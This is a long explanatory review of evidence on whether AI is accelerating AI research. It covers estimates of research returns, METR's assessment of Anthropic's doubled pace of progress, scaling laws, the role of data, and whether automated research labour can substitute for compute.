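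In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed methods of estimating the returns to software research. Ho and Parker Whitfill then estimated these returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. The central estimate of r was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the estimates were so uncertain that, taken together, they ranged from below 1 to above it.

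Another estimate used OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. The company's spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models had roughly tripled each year. With two thirds of the weight on compute, about its share of research spending, r is 0.96.

Ho and Whitfill distrust all of these numbers, including their own. Counting only papers on language leaves out work from other fields, such as residual connections, which transformers often use and which owe a lot to computer vision. Counting only a company's own staff and chips leaves out the academic research it borrows. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r. For output, they had only an average rate of progress and had to assume it was steady, although reasoning models may have sped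 it up.

They also doubt that the research equation applies. Economists designed it for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough AI researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. It also treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, but unlimited copies of GPT-2 would discover very little. And if chips for experiments stay fixed, only the labour share of research effort grows, which by their weights cuts every estimate by two thirds, to below 1.

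### A threshold of 15 per cent per point

As long as people still do part of the research, r is not enough to tell whether the loop sustains itself. The answer also depends on how much a better model adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities and get self-sustaining acceleration if the product is above 1:

r × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of growth in efficiency) > 1

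They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They base the figure for effort on staff at leading companies, which grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips, which grew 3.3-fold. For the last term they use Epoch AI's data, in which multiplying effective compute by e, about 2.7, adds 6.5 points (equivalent to 15 points for a tenfold increase). With r at 1, the product exceeds 1 if each point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort.

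Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points have to double research effort to keep progress from slowing down, so the threshold is a rise in research effort of about 15 per cent per point.

Cunningham and colleagues test whether current AI passes by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When the older model came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster, and an influential trial published that July found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent needed to pass.

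Feedback still has a substantial effect at 9 per cent. Doubling efficiency raises research effort by about half, that extra effort raises efficiency by about half, and each later round adds less. In the long run, a developer that doubled its staff and compute would get nearly five times the efficiency, compared with twice if better AI did not increase research effort.

The comparison is rough. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and if Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is smaller. The threshold also depends heavily on the assumed growth in algorithmic efficiency. The table applies the same formula to several published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping their assumption that research effort triples every year. They calculated only the threefold row themselves.

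| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training only, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training only) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

If Epoch AI's tenfold estimate is right, 9 per cent is already enough, though some of those gains may depend on ever larger training runs.

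Research effort may also have been growing faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its research spending goes to running these models, and because their efficiency figure dates from 2024.

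They expect the gain per point to rise. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, presumably because nobody could hand research work to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can hide such a change. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 20 per cent and the last eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent gain per point would already be at the threshold.

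### Why surveys and code counts run high

The 9 per cent figure depends on what engineers meant by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict reading, under which Anthropic would be just as well off if it had no AI but its staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Its author thinks a gain of that size is very unlikely.

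An engineer who reports a fourfold speedup from Claude may well mean that the tasks they give it go four times as fast. If those tasks used to fill half the week, the same work now takes 62.5 per cent of a week, so the engineer is 1.6 times as productive overall. A research team that is 1.6 times as productive still has to share the same chips for its experiments, so total research effort rises by a smaller factor.

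METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has found that people give poorly calibrated answers to questions like these. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that an earlier model could *not* automate research, and concluded that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Such surveys can therefore overstate or understate how much AI helps, though the fourfold figure is probably too high. In a separate METR survey, technical workers self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

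In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as they did before AI coding tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Easier coding also encourages people to write programs they would once have thought not worth the effort.

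Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure still implies that individual researchers have become more than twice as productive. The size of the gain depends heavily on how well extra code can substitute for other research work. If coding is a third of research work and code can partly replace the rest, eight times the code doubles output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. If instead every result needs as much reading, planning and discussion as before, output can rise by at most half, even if coding takes no time.

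Tom's Hardware reports other internal measures from Anthropic. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. These are large improvements in useful skills, but they don't show that research sped up as much, because a company's real training code may have much less room to improve than a test program does.

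Choosing which experiments to run may matter more than coding speed, since experiments take most of the research compute. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues report, Mythos Preview beat human researchers at AI research decisions 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. AI therefore seems to be acquiring some of the judgement that people often expect to remain human. But the win rate doesn't show how much better the winning choices were, so we can't use it to calculate how many chips they would save. Models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they still fail most complex debugging problems.

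### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring the models a company releases avoids many of these problems. If AI is speeding up research, each new model should arrive sooner or be a bigger improvement on the last.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

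The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers brings the estimate down to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The difference between the estimates matters because a company doesn't build a runaway lead if its rivals speed up just as much.

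*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the speed-up was not caused by faster growth in training compute. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI assistance and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors speed up. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it.

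Anthropic's estimate was similar. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document. The agreement is reassuring, but both organisations used Anthropic's data.

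A doubling was well above what most forecasters had expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). In a METR pilot study in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8 per cent.

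### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the result is more dramatic than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each normally account for half of AI progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

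Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and that compute grows no faster than before, making algorithmic progress x times as fast takes x² times the labour. Progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary increase would be about tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from their internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to that estimate.

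Cotra concludes that if the software loop continues from there and the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* also now expect faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of their scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish of them gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

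The tenfold figure depends heavily on the equal weights. Ho and Whitfill give labour a weight of one third and compute two thirds. With those weights, the same progress takes x³ times the labour, or 8 to 27 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This makes the match with the staff's twelvefold estimate less impressive, especially since self-reports tend to be too high.

Even a true twelvefold gain may not pass the threshold of 15 per cent a point. It would barely pass if it had come over 16 points, but Anthropic's newest internal models are well beyond Opus 4.8. If they score ten points higher, for example, the same gain is spread over 26 points, which is about 10 per cent a point.

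The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the findings concern the automation of AI research and give no evidence on what happens afterwards. Someone who already thought that superintelligence would have to wait for data from fields outside AI research therefore has no reason to change their mind. Tadepalli also considers experimental compute a likely cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experimental compute.

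The tasks in METR's measurement are well specified, and Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to be strongest on tasks like these, where a computer can check the answer quickly. Software, mathematics and algorithm tuning could improve much faster than work that is harder to check. The software loop can run on these narrow skills because they include improving algorithms. But a company that gained a huge lead in them wouldn't necessarily gain a matching lead in persuasion, manufacturing or war.

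### A one-off jump or a loop

One would expect to see a doubled pace early in a self-sustaining acceleration, but also after a single large improvement in how research gets done.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Scores for Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but they began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. If AI assistance were compounding, one might expect the best scores to have sped up twice and to be rising at four times their original pace, but each company's progress has sped up once.

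The simplest explanation would be that both companies gained from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when the estimate includes every developer, since the earlier period then includes OpenAI's acceleration. METR accepts that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. The evidence Anthropic redacted includes METR's case that AI is now responsible for most of the speed-up, so anyone who hasn't seen that case can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

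The timing of individual models suggests that Anthropic's scores both jumped and began rising faster. The unreleased models in METR's chart rule out a jump with no change in pace, although the public models alone could be read as a jump with the first Mythos model and a rise at the old rate otherwise. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a jump followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before. On that reading, part of the measured doubling came from moving to a new class of model, which Anthropic can't repeat every year.

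One year of data could hardly distinguish between these possibilities, even if the scores were exact. In the research equation, with m at 0.3, r at 1 and research effort otherwise tripling every year, a one-off tenfold increase in effort doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. The pace then falls slowly as ideas get harder to find, to 1.56 times the old pace after a year and 1.35 times after two. If instead AI does all the research, m is still 0.3 and r is 1.2, progress speeds itself up, but the pace is only 11 per cent higher after three doublings. METR's estimate of the average pace has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is far too wide to reveal a change that small.

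Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore separates two conclusions that people often conflate: that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson finds METR's evidence strong for the first and moderate for the second, and still considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

On this reasoning, a modest rise in benchmark scores has brought a much larger increase in research labour than Davidson expected. That labour has sped up progress, which has not stalled for lack of chips. This counts against the most pessimistic views about compute but does not rule out a shortage later. Research effort may also be producing more progress than people thought, because some recent gains came from methods such as reinforcement learning that made progress easier for a while.

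Davidson adds that, because progress has become faster, anyone who denies that AI supplied the extra labour has to accept that each unit of effort achieved more, which also strengthens the loop. The argument is sound for the period METR measured. But if the extra progress came from one unusually productive discovery, the next year's effort may achieve less. Cunningham and colleagues also note that AI working alone on algorithms may quickly run into diminishing returns.

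The evidence makes it likely that AI already speeds up research considerably at one leading company, but it doesn't show that r is above 1.

### The measurement that would settle it

The missing number is how much research effort one more point of capability is worth. A developer could estimate it by giving two equally skilled research teams the same problem, such as making language model training more efficient. One team would get a model that is 4.5 points better. The other would get the older model but twice as many people and twice as much compute, for both experiments and AI assistants. If the team with the better model made at least as much progress, 4.5 points would be worth a doubling of research effort, or about 15 per cent a point.

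Such a trial would be expensive, and results from small training runs might not carry over to large ones. To replace part of it more cheaply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would have the same problems as other self-reports, though managers who compete for chips every week may have a better sense of how resources affect progress than engineers have of their own productivity.

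The trial would measure the gain per point, but the threshold that gain has to beat depends on r. To estimate r, outsiders would need developers to publish how much compute they have used to train their models since 2024, and how their research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI. Developers already have these figures. If both the gain per point and r were measured again for each new generation of models, outsiders could tell whether the gain was approaching the threshold before it became obvious from the pace of progress.

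## What more compute and data buy

A developer whose research is no better than its rivals' can still pull ahead by training on more chips or better data. The size of its lead depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Cunningham and colleagues consider the effect of compute on capability the best-measured part of the software loop, but researchers know much less about the effect of data.

### Ten times the compute

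A language model first learns by predicting the next token in text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Developers call this stage pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example "I really like chocolate", in which the model assigns some probability to "chocolate" based on the first three words. The model's *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the correct next tokens, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

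In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results. Developers have since added a lot of other training after pretraining, but Cunningham and colleagues still treat this *Chinchilla scaling law* as the basic account of how compute and data reduce loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. An infinitely large model trained on infinite data would still have a loss of 1.69, because text is never fully predictable. Any loss above that is the *reducible loss*.

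Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. If a developer splits extra compute optimally between a larger model and more data, the reducible loss is proportional to compute^−0.154, where 0.154 is (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28). Twice the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by 10 per cent, ten times the compute cuts it by about 30 per cent, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

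For Chinchilla itself, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to about 1.86. Small changes in loss like this one can go with large changes in what a model can do.

Doubling compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and multiplying it by ten adds about 15. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these gains have stayed roughly constant over many orders of magnitude of compute. A leader with twice its rival's compute is therefore about 4.5 points ahead whether the two are training small models or huge ones. Each further 15 points takes ten times as much compute as the previous 15.

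Dividing points by the number gained per year converts them into time. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 147.1 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 13 points a year. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models have recently gained about 29 points a year, according to the trend line that dprkay takes from METR's chart.

| Advantage in training compute | Points | Time ahead at 13 points a year | Time ahead at 29 points a year |
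|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 3 times | 7 | 7 months | 3 months |
| 10 times | 15 | 14 months | 6 months |
| 100 times | 30 | 28 months | 12 months |

A leader with twice its rival's training compute is only a few months ahead if its methods are no better. When everyone advances faster, the same compute advantage puts the leader ahead by less time, although the gap in points stays the same.

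A better model also does more work on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues infer from older research on the trade-off between training and running models that one more ECI point has the same effect as adding 16 to 35 per cent more chips to run AI researchers. On that estimate, a developer with twice the training compute would get two to four times as much research labour from the same inference chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models.

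### Better methods or more chips

A gain of 13 points a year corresponds to a 7.4-fold rise in effective compute. If training compute stayed flat, algorithmic efficiency must have risen 7.4-fold. If training compute quadrupled, which is roughly its average yearly growth since 2010, efficiency less than doubled. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing how much compute the newest models used.

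Most estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency are between 3 and 10 times, with very wide margins of error. The best-known threefold estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

One way to estimate the gain in efficiency is to choose a level of capability and track how much compute models need to reach it. There are so few models to compare that the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would rise 240 million-fold in a year. Another way is to fit a statistical model to compute, capability and release dates, but one such study assumed that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the study's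 estimate could be as much as nine times the true growth rate.

Faster progress in training methods shortens a lead based on chips, provided the methods spread. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute but can use the same methods once they become known. The follower can match the leader's present model in about a year if training efficiency rises tenfold a year, and in about two years if it rises threefold a year.

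Some methods help much more in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language model. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 calculations, the total gain from all improvements would exceed 20,000-fold. Most of that gain would come from switching to transformers and from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data. Other improvements added little and seemed to help about equally at every scale.

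Cunningham and colleagues report that the total gain averaged about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. Epoch AI puts it at 2.2-fold for runs of 10^23 calculations. However, the experiments used no more than 10^18 calculations, so the large-scale figures depend on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that a company on fixed hardware would miss out on gains that depend on scale, but expects the effect to be small. He explains why with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 calculations to match the 2026 model, its methods appear to have become 3.3 times as efficient.

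The company can find out how much it would have gained on fixed hardware by applying its 2026 methods to a training run of only 10^25 calculations. If its 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 calculations to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5-fold. Scale inflates the first figure only slightly because compute just tripled between the two models.

Even that difference could matter because, with these numbers, it would lower the estimated returns to software research (r) by about a quarter, and most estimates of r are close to the threshold of 1. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the corrected figure, which only they can calculate.

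### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency rose tenfold every year, the newer model should need about a millionth of the compute to match a given level of performance, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI finds this suspicious and cites the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of the gain came from better data. Developers have moved from messy web pages to heavily filtered text and *synthetic data*, which AI models write.

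Training a small model on a larger model's outputs, called *distillation*, can bring especially large efficiency gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. But somebody has to build the larger model first, so distillation helps followers catch up much more than it helps a leader advance.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the contribution of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained models using different combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 calculations. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

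The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to about 44-fold over six years. That is slightly less than twofold a year, well below the usual estimates of 3-fold to 10-fold a year. The missing progress may have come from later stages of training, private data or methods that work best at scale, none of which the experiment covered.

Patel and Han also give reasons why data may matter less for large models. A small model has limited capacity, so its developer has to choose the text carefully. A large model can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering might even hurt a large model by leaving so little text that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times. The better designs may also have been most valuable for making huge training runs possible, which a test on small models can't measure.

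The data in this experiment was public, so any developer could benefit from it. Private data is more likely to create a lead. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including *training environments*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. A rich developer can buy more from such suppliers than a poor one, but the suppliers can also sell to its rivals.

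The effect of this spending on capability is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of how much developers spend on data. They also note that developers have published very little about how results improve with scale in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses these environments.

Data from an AI's own users is harder for rivals to get, but volume alone is worth little to a developer that already has plenty of text. In the Chinchilla formula, ten times the data nearly halves the part of the loss that depends on data, but training a model of the same size on it takes ten times the compute. To be worth much, user data has to contain something the model can't learn from other data, such as how people correct an AI agent that has gone wrong halfway through a long task.

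None of these findings shows that a data loop favours the leader. It would do so only if having more users improved the leader's next model enough to widen the gap. A developer could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with a year of user data and one without, and then repeating the comparison with only as much user data as a smaller rival would have. If the smaller amount helped nearly as much, the leader's extra users would be giving it very little advantage.

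Data might instead improve through the software loop. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find better training data by trial and error, training models on different collections and comparing the results. Epoch AI thinks AI might set off an intelligence explosion only by building better training environments, though it isn't sure this is possible. A major unknown is whether synthetic data can usefully enlarge the supply of text. If it can't, improvements in pretraining data will eventually stall.

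### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed evidence of its pretraining progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argued that AI companies should compare their models' loss and use it to set shared safety standards. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, the typical chance that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 per cent. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where that chance would be about even. It also thinks an avalanche of advances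 in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

In METR's analysis of these data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

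The slow period makes the change look more dramatic. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem and then released the accumulated progress all at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms.

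The loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year over the three and a half years from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. That is about twice the slow rate and a little over a quarter of the fast rate of 0.156. If gw is right, this average is a better guide to the future than the recent months. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year through 2027, that would count against gw's explanation, which implies that the backlog would have run out by then.

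The measurements may be imperfect too. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The sample of test code is also small. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

The chart also doesn't show how much compute each model used, which Raschka would like OpenAI to disclose. Estimating it from the loss requires knowing the lowest possible loss on this code. With Chinchilla's exponent, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 3 times the effective compute if that minimum is 0, 19 times if it is 0.5, and 3,500 times if it is 0.7. The exponent may well differ for OpenAI's code.

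Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss began falling faster than its earlier trend, but ECI, a broader measure of capability, did not break from its own trend. In a research note, METR hypothesized that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

Capability can also rise without any fall in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. If the scores use the ECI scale, a developer would normally need about 30 times the training compute to gain 22 points.

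In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose at 52 per cent of the rate of the best open-weight scores. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining, although Ivanov isn't sure the same holds for the leading private models.

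Gains from later training may be less general than gains from pretraining. Epoch AI found that progress in capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on coding tasks that allow five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such tasks.

### Anthropic's account

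In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so companies that agreed to limit loss could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

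Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest, such as Mythos, may have used more.

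About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed could do 10^26 calculations in 100 days. A follower doesn't need the world's largest data centre, but it does need to know Anthropic's methods. backslashN worries that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may therefore fail to stop dangerous models.

Kaplan says that outsiders have typically overestimated the training compute of Claude models. If so, studies that relied on those estimates probably understated how fast efficiency has been rising, because they would have attributed some of the newer models' gains from better methods to extra compute.

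Anthropic's Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to run experiments to find better methods. A rival may have enough chips to match a company's final training runs, but the experiments behind those runs use far more.

### Whether AI labour can replace compute

How much automated research speeds up progress on fixed hardware depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a *constant-elasticity production function*:

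Y = [½·C^ρ + ½·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, C is research compute and L is research labour. All three start at 1. The parameter ρ, which is unrelated to the ρ in Sytsma's model, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) uses this equation with the same weights of ½ each.

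If ρ is below 0, compute limits the speed of progress. With ρ = −0.2 and C fixed at 1, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y approaches (½)^−5 = 32. Even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers couldn't make progress more than 32 times as fast. The table shows how quickly progress approaches this limit.

| Research labour | Speed if ρ = −0.4 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = 0 |
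|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at somewhere between 2 and 100 times. Epoch AI has used a value of −0.4, based on American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion could end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Progress would slow as the speed-up approached its limit, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort could no longer grow.

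#### Whitfill and Wu's test

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour, using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, it requires r multiplied by labour's share of research to be above 1. If σ is below 1, it requires each discovery to make the next one easier. If discoveries did get easier in this way, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

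One study used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace staff with compute should buy much more compute per employee when the price of compute falls.

In the version of the test that counts raw compute, σ is 2.58. When the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. Compute and labour therefore look like good substitutes, and an explosion on fixed hardware is possible.

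The alternative version, which counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

The versions give different results because training runs grew so quickly. Calculations became much cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment needed so many more of them that its price rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the relevant input is raw compute, they shifted spending toward an input that had become cheaper, which is consistent with compute and labor being substitutes. If it is large experiments, their share of spending grew even as they became more expensive, which is consistent with companies being unable to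 do without them.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. The estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year implies 9 to 1. Using the wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but could distort both results if it had changed.

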